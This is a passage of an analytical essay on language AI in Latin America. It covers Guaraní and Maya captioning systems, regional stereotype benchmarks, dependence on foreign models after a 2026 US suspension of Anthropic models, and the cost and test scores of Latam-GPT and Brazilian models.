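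The overall winner was the system described in *Retrieval-Augmented Long-Context Translation for Cultural Image Captioning* (Dhawan, Driggers-Ellis and colleagues, 2026). One model described each picture in Spanish. A search program then looked up similar Spanish sentences that already had translations, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used these as examples to write the caption. For Guaraní, the system scored 48.2 on the practice pictures, more than twice the organisers' baseline, but 23.1 on the real test, only 15% above the baseline. The prompts for each practice picture had included captions for the other 49, so the model could copy their style closely, and the researchers had warned that this might inflate the practice scores.

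For Yucatec Maya, the researchers had no parallel texts to search, so Gemini had only the practice captions to imitate, and its score fell from 26.3 in practice to 21.1 on the test. Lara and Raval (2026), in *From Machine Translation to Image Captioning*, instead fine-tuned Aya Vision 32B, a model that handles both images and text. They trained it first on translations from the earlier competitions and then on the captions.

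Smaller projects in individual languages continue. *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (2026) presents an open translation system for an Amazonian language, and *Improving Indigenous Language Machine Translation with Synthetic Data and Language-Specific Preprocessing* (2026) describes fine-tuning a translation model on sentences that another model had translated. Such work often needs more knowledge of the language than computing power, so it is one of the few areas where local researchers in a region short of chips start with an advantage. Contreras's translation models had about 11.5 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading model, and a careful list of suffixes improved them more than many extra GPUs would have.

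### Stereotypes written by teachers and students

Models also repeat people's prejudices about each other, which differ between places such as Córdoba and Chicago. Benotti, Laura Alonso Alemany and Beatriz Busaniche, who all signed the Montevideo Declaration, have worked on this with Fundación Vía Libre. Alonso Alemany and Hernán Maina designed early versions of EDIA, the stereotype-checking tool shown at Khipu in 2023.

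In *HESEIA* (2025), Ivetta, Gomez and colleagues, including Benotti and Busaniche, describe using EDIA in a 2024 course for high-school teachers. In total, 370 teachers and 5,370 students from 189 schools took part. In one exercise, teachers sat in groups of about eight by school subject, and each wrote at least two sentences expressing a prejudice relevant to that subject. They changed one detail at a time to make pairs, such as "A teacher from Buenos Aires is rich" and "A teacher from Buenos Aires is poor". They then passed the sheets around for colleagues to fill in, folded to hide earlier answers. When the sheets came back, the teachers could see that even people from the same region disagreed about what the prejudices were.

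Teachers later ran lessons on the subject with their own classes, using EDIA, paper or a method of their own. The resulting collection, also called HESEIA, has 45,416 sentences in Spanish. The students' sentences include claims that poor people pollute more and that *cuarteto*, Córdoba's popular dance music, is for the uneducated. In almost every category, more than half of the sentences also involve another category, for instance combining poverty with being Bolivian. The older American collections mostly treat categories one at a time.

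The researchers tested four models on the sentences and compared the results with those for existing collections. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered that it didn't know whether the sentence expressed a stereotype for 53% of the HESEIA sentences and 33% of those in a Spanish adaptation of an American collection. When it did recognise a stereotype, it failed to reject it 44% of the time on HESEIA and 19% on the Spanish adaptation. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B also did worse on HESEIA on both measures. Ivetta, Gomez and colleagues conclude that models are better prepared for stereotypes from other regions.

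That is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. HESEIA doesn't mark which sentence in a pair is the stereotype and which is its opposite, so a model that treats "A teacher from Buenos Aires is rich" as puzzling may be right. Some sentences, such as one saying that wind power is accessible to the rich, would puzzle a person. Mistral 7B failed to reject between 75% and 97% of the stereotypes in every collection, which suggests that it accepts nearly any statement. The teachers were volunteers, nearly all from Córdoba and the surrounding area, and nobody from elsewhere checked the sentences. HESEIA is a rich record of prejudices in one Argentine province, but the claim about Latin America goes further than the data.

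The course's benefit to the teachers is more certain. Before it, most gave neutral answers to statements such as "AI systems have no opinions and cannot discriminate". Afterwards, more than 60% disagreed with each of the five statements in the questionnaire.

*Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)* (Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues, 2025) describes a later collection with a wider reach. At a workshop during Khipu's 2025 meeting in Santiago, and then in an online event, 83 people from 15 countries recorded what people in their region associate with various nationalities. The team wrote software that showed each participant associations others had just added, so that people spent less time repeating the obvious ones. Benotti is again a co-author, as are two researchers at Google, one of Khipu's sponsors. Participants were more willing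 to confirm good things about their own country than bad ones. On a scale of 1 to 5 for how well known an association was, they gave the positive ones an average of 4.27 and the negative ones 3.51.

The researchers then asked the models 4,718 multiple-choice questions about which country goes with an association, with "Unknown" as one of the options. The bias score is 0 if a model shows no preference for the stereotyped answer and 1 if it always chooses it. A model that answers "Unknown" 60% of the time and otherwise always chooses the stereotyped country would get 0.4. GPT-5.2 scored 0.41, Gemini 3 Flash 0.52 and DeepSeek V3.2 0.53. On a well-known American test, the same models scored 0.02, 0.02 and 0.05. Telling a model to remove the bias from its first answer cut the score by an average of 76% on the other collections but only 54% on this one.

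Developers have evidently trained their models to pass the American test, or something close to it, and the training has not carried over. But the LACES score also counts associations that aren't prejudiced. The largest topic is food and drink, with 792 associations, while negative traits account for 338, or 7%. One entry links Chile with *piscola*, a drink of pisco and cola. A model that names Chile counts as biased, although it would earn credit for such knowledge on LatamQA. A score for the negative traits alone would be much more informative, and the data to calculate it already exist. *SESGO* (2025) avoids some of the problem by concentrating on discrimination, with 4,156 Spanish prompts about gender, race, class and migration in Latin America.

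### Whether the gaps close as models grow

If foreign developers are going to close these gaps anyway, the region's researchers could spend their scarce time on something else. There is good evidence that foreign developers will do so for standard Spanish and Portuguese. OpenAI's change of vocabulary after GPT-4 removed about half of the extra tokens that Spanish needs compared with English and two-thirds of those for Portuguese, but only about a quarter of those for Quechua and Guaraní.

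Larger models also did better on cultural knowledge, at least within one family. From Mistral Small to Mistral Large, accuracy on Latin American questions rose by about seven points and Spain's lead shrank from 5.8 points to 2.2. But Qwen3 and Kimi K2, which are very large, did worse than Mistral Small and had a wider lead for Spain. The choice of training data seems to matter at least as much as model size, and outsiders can't see what Mistral did differently.

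Results for Guaraní are similar. When Dhawan and colleagues tested several models on the practice captions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 23.5 and the smaller GPT-4o mini 23.6, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, also a small model, scored 32.1 without any of the practice captions in its prompt. Gemini's score depended largely on a set of artificial Guaraní captions from which the search program took its examples. With only the genuine parallel texts, it scored about 21 to 23.

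On the Spanish adaptation of the American test, larger models largely relied more on stereotypes when the text itself gave the right answer. Newer models have not improved steadily on LACES, where a lower score is better. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.53, the later GPT-4o mini scored 0.68, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.41.

None of these measurements covers the most capable models of late 2026, which may do better than the earlier ones. Larger models learn more from the same text, but they can't learn from conversations that nobody has written down. For a language like Bribri, speakers would have to supply most of the data a better model needs.

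## Dependence on foreign models and attempts to build regional ones

Even if Bribri speakers wrote down enough conversations to improve a language model, a foreign company would probably be the one to train and run it at present. The signatories of the Montevideo Declaration wanted Latin American countries to decide their own AI strategy and rules. Dependence on foreign models limits their ability to do this, to a degree that varies with what a country gets from abroad and how quickly the supplier could stop providing it.

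### Five layers

A chatbot that answers vaccination questions for a health ministry, for example, uses a base model that somebody has adapted to the ministry's needs. The model runs on chips that a cloud company usually owns and rents out, and a software team has built the application that the public uses.

| Layer | Who mostly controls it | What someone abroad could cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia and a few other American designers, with factories mainly in Taiwan | New chips, but not those already installed |
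| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Computing time and access to stored data |
| Base model, closed | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | All use of the model, within hours |
| Base model, open-weight | Meta and Chinese developers | Later versions, but not downloaded copies |
| Adaptation | Whoever has the weights, the data and the skills | Little if the weights are open, everything if they are closed |
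| Application | Local teams, and foreign firms for general chatbots | Whatever the application rents from the other layers |

Latin Americans have more control over AI work that is closer to the user. At a November 2025 session of the region's internet governance forum, Emilia Echeveste of Fundación Vía Libre said that EDIA, a tool for checking models for stereotypes, runs on a university server in San Francisco, in the Argentine province of Córdoba, "not in the United States" (LACIGF, *Inteligencia artificial local y contextual, alternativas para economías digitales sostenibles*, 2025). Most of the models that people check with it still come from abroad.

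Most people who use AI use foreign products directly. Microsoft estimates that 24% of working-age people in Chile and 20.2% in Brazil used AI in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 18.8% worldwide, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026).

Chips are the part of AI that countries are least likely to control. Ana Valdivia of the Oxford Internet Institute argues that digital sovereignty over chips is impossible because they need cobalt, tungsten, copper and aluminium from many countries. In Digital Watch's *WS #466 AI at a Crossroads Between Sovereignty and Sustainability* (2025), a record of a UN forum session, Valdivia proposes "digital solidarity" between states instead. The point about minerals is correct, but it applies to every country, including the United States, and leaves out a difference in power. Washington can switch off a model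 in Argentina, which has no equivalent power over the United States. Chile has a lot of copper, but withholding it would take months to have an effect and would hurt Chile first.

Germán López Ardila, of a Colombian technology industry association, told the Córdoba session that hardly any other country will build as many data centres as the United States or China, so Latin Americans should cooperate and use existing cloud services. This is good advice on cost, but seven months later the US government showed how fast such a service can stop.

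### The models Washington switched off

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the most capable model on general sale, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a US export-control directive ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

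The cut-off took less than five hours. Willison (2026), a programmer, was running a script that greeted Fable 5 once a minute. At 9:59 that evening, Washington time, he got an error message suggesting the older Opus 4.8 instead.

The government apparently imposed the controls because of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safety restrictions. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some "trusted" American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

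Users in Latin America therefore lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, after having had it for three. Nobody seems to have counted these users, and the evidence of harm is mostly anecdotal. *Lo que el apagón de la IA más poderosa del mundo revela* (2026), a column published by the Argentine news site Infobae midway through the suspension, describes an automated analysis that took under three hours with Fable 5, down from seven to eight. Losing the model added at least four hours to each of the writer's runs. In El Comercio's *La IA también tendrá fronteras*, a Peruvian columnist laments the loss of Fable 5 but says the real question is whether countries without capabilities of their own will get such technologies on equal terms.

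Three days is too short for a hospital or ministry to have come to rely on a model, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. The damage would have been far greater if the order had covered a model that people had been building on for a year. Americans also lost access at first. The unequal treatment began when Mythos 5 partially returned, and it happened again with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. From 26 June, OpenAI offered that model only to about twenty partners whom US officials had approved individually, and everyone else waited until 9 July, as Infobae's *La soberanía tecnológica en juego* (2026) recounts.

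The order depended on nationality and not on place. An American in Buenos Aires was free to use Fable 5 in principle, and an Argentine in California was not. (The Infobae column on sovereignty gets this wrong when it says that an American living in Berlin would have been under the same restriction.)

Whether this happens again depends partly on how Washington decides which models to control. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two approaches. Officials could restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do something that existing models don't, which would keep restrictions rare. Or they could restrict any model with a sensitive ability, even if other available models have it too, which would cover nearly every leading model. The second approach is easier to administer because officials don't have to know what other models can do. Hoefer also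 defends its logic on the grounds that an ability can't be taken back once it has spread. A Latin American government that buys access to leading models should probably plan for the broader approach.

The order also resembles what the declaration's signatories requested when they asked for instruments to suspend technologies whose risks are unacceptable. A government judged a risk unacceptable and suspended the technology within an afternoon. Anthropic objected to the procedure, saying governments should be able to block unsafe systems, but through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The signatories had also asked for clear and transparent criteria.

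### Data as grain

Luciana Benotti compares the data trade to exporting grain and importing processed food, a form of dependence that exists even when nobody cuts off access. Her complaint is usually called data extractivism, in which firms take raw data and cheap labelling work from a region and sell finished products back to it. At the Córdoba session, Jamila Venturini of the digital-rights group Derechos Digitales extended the complaint to the energy and raw materials that the region sends abroad for AI.

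Nobody seems to have answered Benotti by name, but the analogy is open to several objections. Argentina no longer has a tonne of wheat once it is shipped from Rosario, but a newspaper still has its archive after a company copies it. The newspaper can still lose income if people read a chatbot's summary instead of its articles. Benotti's proposal is consistent with this, since she wants a discussion of how to tax the profits that companies make from the region's data and doesn't ask them to stop using it.

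A harder objection to making companies pay for Latin American text is that it could worsen the language coverage the region already complains about. Spanish makes up only about 4% of the data used to train large models and Portuguese about 2%, according to estimates that Latam-GPT's developers cite. A price discourages use, and if developers used less text from Latin America, their models would contain even less information about the region. Someone can consistently want companies to use more of the region's text and pay for it, but the two demands conflict in a negotiation. A tax would also be hard to set. Even if governments agreed to divide the money by each language's share of the training text, some of the combined 6% would belong to Spain and Portugal, and companies would argue that most of their profit came from chips and engineers.

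The analogy fits physical resources and labour better. Water used to cool a data centre isn't available to people living nearby. Valdivia told the UN forum that data centres in the Mexican state of Querétaro have water around the clock, while nearby communities get it for an hour a week. Data labelling also resembles farm work, because the worker is paid once, usually badly, and has no share in what the buyer makes from it.

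Benotti's answer to dependence was to do the processing locally. Massare quotes her as calling it "a lie" that local AI is expensive, because so much software is open. She saw a big opportunity in fine-tuning large models for a particular variety of Spanish, so that a shop's recommendation system, for example, would work better than with a generic model. She also warned that the region needed more specialists to do this. Her claim about cost is right for narrow tools like that one, but it's less clear for general models, and the region has since tried to build one.

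### BETO

The first well-known attempt at a regional language model was BETO, a Spanish-language model. A team at the University of Chile trained it on processors that Google lent to participants at Khipu's 2019 meeting.

BETO follows BERT, a design that Google published in 2018. Developers hide some of the words in a text and train the model to guess them from the words on both sides. These models are good at sorting and searching text, for example telling complaints from questions, but they don't write it. BETO has roughly 110 million parameters, like the smaller of Google's original BERT models, so it runs on a single ordinary graphics card.

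Khipu presents BETO as one of the highlights of the meeting. It was an achievement, though Google supplied the design and the chips. The resulting model was the team's own, and its public weights kept working after the free computing time ran out. If the students had spent those months building an application on a Google language service, it would have stopped working if Google closed the service or raised the price.

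BETO shows that people can depend on a foreign company once, to train a model, without depending on it to use the model. It doesn't show that they can keep up, because each new model needs chips again and models have grown. A typical large open-weight model has 70 billion parameters, over 600 times as many as BETO, and a donation made at a conference is unlikely to be enough to train one.

### Latam-GPT

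Latam-GPT's developers relied on American chips and an American design to build the 70-billion-parameter model. CENIA, the Chilean centre that helps produce the regional AI index, coordinated the project and presented the model on 10 February 2026. La Opinión's *Lanzan Latam-GPT* (2026) lists the main partners as Chile's science ministry, the development bank CAF, Amazon Web Services and the technology centre Data Observatory. More than 100 professionals at about 60 institutions in 15 countries took part, according to La Tercera's *LatamGPT*. The model's documentation now gives the number of institutions as more than 75.

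CENIA built the model from Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model that the American company Meta released in 2024. It first used continued pre-training, which works like ordinary pre-training but starts from the weights of an already trained model. A shorter round of fine-tuning then taught the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

The region's contribution was the new text. Computer Weekly's *Latam-GPT* reports that the project gathered 18 terabytes of material, which came to more than 300 billion tokens of plain text, or about 230 billion words. Its sources include universities, national libraries and parliaments, and many of their documents had never been in a web collection. CENIA says it obtained the text under explicit permissions and licences, which makes the project a partial answer to data extractivism.

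Rodrigo Durán, CENIA's executive director, calls including Indigenous languages an "ethical and technical priority" in El Español's *Latam GPT se hace realidad* (2026), but it is a priority for later versions. The developers optimised the current model only for Spanish, Portuguese and English, according to its documentation on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

The public could not download the weights until 1 June, nearly four months after the presentation in Santiago. According to the documentation, a technical report and the training text will follow "soon". The model was presented as open source, but its users are bound by Meta's licence, which is also why its official name begins with "Llama". By late July the project's own page, LatamGPT, showed 891 downloads.

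The model is also hard to run. Its 70 billion parameters take two bytes each at the usual precision, so the weights alone fill 140 gigabytes of graphics memory, and the developers recommend using several high-memory chips. Universities without such chips can rent access from a hosting company such as Featherless (*Llama 3.1 70B LatamGPT SFT 1.0*, 2026), but they then depend on the cloud again.

CENIA also depends on American cloud companies. It trained the first version of its model on Amazon's cloud, and by October 2026 the model was running on Microsoft's. Under a two-year memorandum with CENIA, Microsoft contributes technical help and $250,000 in computing credits, valid until February 2027. The move from Amazon to Microsoft is mildly reassuring, because a customer who can change suppliers is harder to pressure, but an order from Washington would bind both companies. CENIA plans to train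 later versions on a $4.5 million supercomputer at the University of Tarapacá, in northern Chile, which would end its dependence on the cloud companies but not on chip makers.

### What it costs to train a model

The Rio Times' *Chile Launches Latin America's Own AI Model for $550,000* says that CAF and CENIA paid for the project. For 100 people working over two years, $550,000 comes to $5,500 per person in total, so it can't include most of their salaries.

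The cost of the computing is easier to estimate. Omar Florez, who leads the project's pre-training, uses the standard estimate that training takes about 6 × parameters × training tokens operations. For every token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per parameter. In *Latam GPT*, a talk in Lima, Florez (2026) compared continued pre-training with training a model of the same size from scratch on 2 trillion tokens. The last row below extends the from-scratch figures to the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama.

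| Training run for a 70-billion-parameter model | Tokens | Operations | Days on 128 Nvidia H200 chips | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue from Llama 3.1, as CENIA did | 300 billion | 1.26 × 10²³ | 6 | $360,000 |
| Start from scratch with a modest collection | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 39 | $1.2 million |
| Start from scratch with as much text as Llama | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | about 290 | about $9 million |

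The training times are too optimistic, because they imply that each chip does nearly 2,000 trillion operations a second. That is about the maximum Nvidia advertises, and real training runs are considerably slower. Rafael Mattje of Amazon said at the launch that the company had helped cut the training time from 25 days to nine. Continued pre-training needs 15% as many operations as the modest run from scratch but costs 30% as much, perhaps because the $360,000 also covers trial runs.

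CENIA carried out about 2% of the operations that went into Latam-GPT, and Meta carried out the rest. Starting from scratch with 2 trillion tokens would have cost three times as much and probably produced a worse model, because it would have been trained on less than a seventh as much text as Llama.

CENIA's director, Álvaro Soto, told RedCLARA that no single country in the region can supply the computing for large models. That is true of the leading models, but several Latin American governments could afford the $360,000 alone, which is less than eleven postdoctoral researchers in Chile are paid in a year. Data is a better reason to work together, because the libraries of twenty countries hold more than those of any one country.

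### What the extra training gained and lost

Training a model further on new text tends to erase some of what it learned before, because the same weights store the old knowledge and the new. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Florez reports that accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 73% to 63% in the project's experiments. Smaller adjustments to the weights reduce the loss but slow the learning of new material. Developers can also mix in text similar to the original training data. Florez's team tried both methods, mixing in science and mathematics text.

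CENIA released Latam-GPT's weights without test scores. A language-model researcher who blogs as vgaraujov and knows some of the project's members ran the first public comparison. *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)* compares Latam-GPT with Meta's conversation-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B and with two newer, smaller open-weight models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6. All the tests were in Spanish, and the table gives scores out of 100.

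| Test | Questions | Latam-GPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO (Latin American culture) | 104,847 | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque (Latin American culture) | 500 | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX (academic reasoning) | 11,759 | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 250 | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 2,742 | 51.2 | 50.4 | not valid | 52.0 |

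CENIA's team made both cultural tests. It generated CHOCLO automatically from Wikidata, the structured database behind Wikipedia, and built Trueque from questions that Latin American users typed into a public chat over six months. Another language model judged whether each answer matched the reference answer. Gemma scored below chance on the medical exams three times, almost certainly because of a fault in the test set-up.

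vgaraujov attributes Latam-GPT's lead on CHOCLO to regional training text containing facts that the newer models had never seen. The scores only partly support this. Latam-GPT beats Gemma by 8.2 points, but its base model, Llama, already beats Gemma by 6.3 without the regional text, possibly because a bigger model stores more obscure facts. The regional text added 1.9 points, or about 2,000 more correct answers out of nearly 105,000. This is a real gain on so large a test, but a small one for 300 billion tokens. On Trueque, the gain is 13 questions out of 500, which could be luck, and Gemma easily outscores Latam-GPT.

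Continued pre-training may not explain all of the nearly 16-point loss on MMLU-ProX, since Meta's fine-tuning for conversation was probably better than CENIA's. Separating the two effects would require the weights from before the last training stage, which CENIA has not published. Durán conceded at the launch that the model was behind on complex reasoning, but said that it answers more accurately about Latin America. That claim is fair when the model is compared with Llama, but whether it holds against newer models depends on the test.

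### Brazilian models

Brazilians had already used the same method. In *Sabiá* (2023), Pires, Abonizio and colleagues, from the company Maritaca AI and the University of Campinas, continued training Meta's first LLaMA and another open model on Portuguese text, using at most 3% of the computing that the original developers had used. Their largest model, with 65 billion parameters, matched the version of GPT-3.5 that then powered ChatGPT on a set of 14 Portuguese tests. Most of the benefit came from learning facts about Brazil rather than from better Portuguese. The result was much better for the money than Latam-GPT's, but the comparison is unfair because the first LLaMA had seen far less Portuguese than Llama 3.1 had seen Spanish. As base models improve, training on regional text adds less.

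Maritaca sells access to its later models over the internet. Buying that access removes one kind of dependence for a Brazilian ministry, because a Brazilian court can enforce the contract. The ministry still can't inspect the weights or keep a copy.

TeenyTinyLlama (Corrêa et al., 2024) is a pair of models that a team led by a Brazilian researcher trained from scratch in Brazilian Portuguese. The larger has 460 million parameters. By the formula above, training it takes about 150 times less computation per token than training a 70-billion-parameter model, so a university group can afford it. The team released both models under a permissive licence, with no foreign company's conditions. Models this small are useful for research and simple tasks but can't replace a general assistant.

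Brazil's WideLabs also worked with a Chilean engineering institute on PatagonIA. PatagonIA's LatamQA score suggests it may be the strongest regional model on cultural knowledge, but Karmim and colleagues reported no score for Latam-GPT, so nobody can yet compare the two models on this test.

### Whether to train, adapt or keep a copy

Money is a weak objection to regional models, because a public body that spends $550,000 on one and learns from it has not been reckless. The time of 100 skilled people is a stronger objection in a region with few of them.

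A stronger objection is that the base model is outdated. Llama 3.1 was nearly two years old when Latam-GPT's weights came out, and a Google model less than half its size was 37 points ahead on academic reasoning. In a second, more critical post, *Local Knowledge at a Price*, vgaraujov argues that an adapted model inherits the base model's performance limits, and that newer models will always overtake it before the work is done. Brookings' *Latam GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* adds that it also inherits the base model's tokenizer and cultural biases.

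People often cite the June suspension as a reason to build regional models, but Latam-GPT would not have helped users who lost Fable 5. They could still use Opus 4.8, which was far more capable than Latam-GPT. If the US government had cut off every American model at once, the best substitute would have been a strong open-weight model. The strongest of these are Chinese, such as Moonshot's Kimi models. They are some months behind the leading closed models, but most ministries would hardly notice the difference.

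Relying on Chinese models has its own risks. Chinese companies can stop publishing weights at any time, and Chinese law restricts what their models may say about some political subjects. El Comercio's columnist warns that no foreign offer is innocent, and that people who use free services may give up their data and become dependent. That is true of a Chinese chatbot used over the internet, but a downloaded model running in Montevideo sends nothing to its maker unless somebody has connected it badly.

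A copy of a model is only useful to someone who can run it. A model with a trillion parameters, such as Kimi K2, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so it needs at least eight H200 chips to answer a single question. Ten countries in the region have no high-performance computing. A few shared machines that can run the best open models, and people who have practised running them, would protect the region against a repeat of what happened in June better than a new regional model would.

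The case for regional models is stronger on skills and data. Soto told La Tercera that sovereignty means building local capacity "to sit at the table" and have a say, and that relying entirely on developments elsewhere is a little naive. Engineers who have trained a 70-billion-parameter model know what can go wrong and are well placed to check a vendor's claims. The region could have trained some of these engineers on smaller models for less money, but that might not have drawn the same enthusiasm from 15 countries.

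The text should stay useful longer than the model weights. CENIA can train a newer base model on its 300 billion tokens for about the price of the first run, and vgaraujov suggests also offering the region's data to every developer, so that all models learn it. Applications could also look up facts in such a collection when answering a question, without any training. Sharing the data is probably the best plan for users, but it means giving the data away, this time already cleaned and sorted. CENIA could charge large companies for a licence and let universities use the text free, but the institutions that contributed it would have to agree, and the developers might decide they don't need it.

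Open weights prevent the US government from switching off a model used in Brazil, but they also make a dangerous model harder to regulate. A Brazilian regulator that suspended one could keep it out of hospitals and police forces but could not remove copies from private machines.
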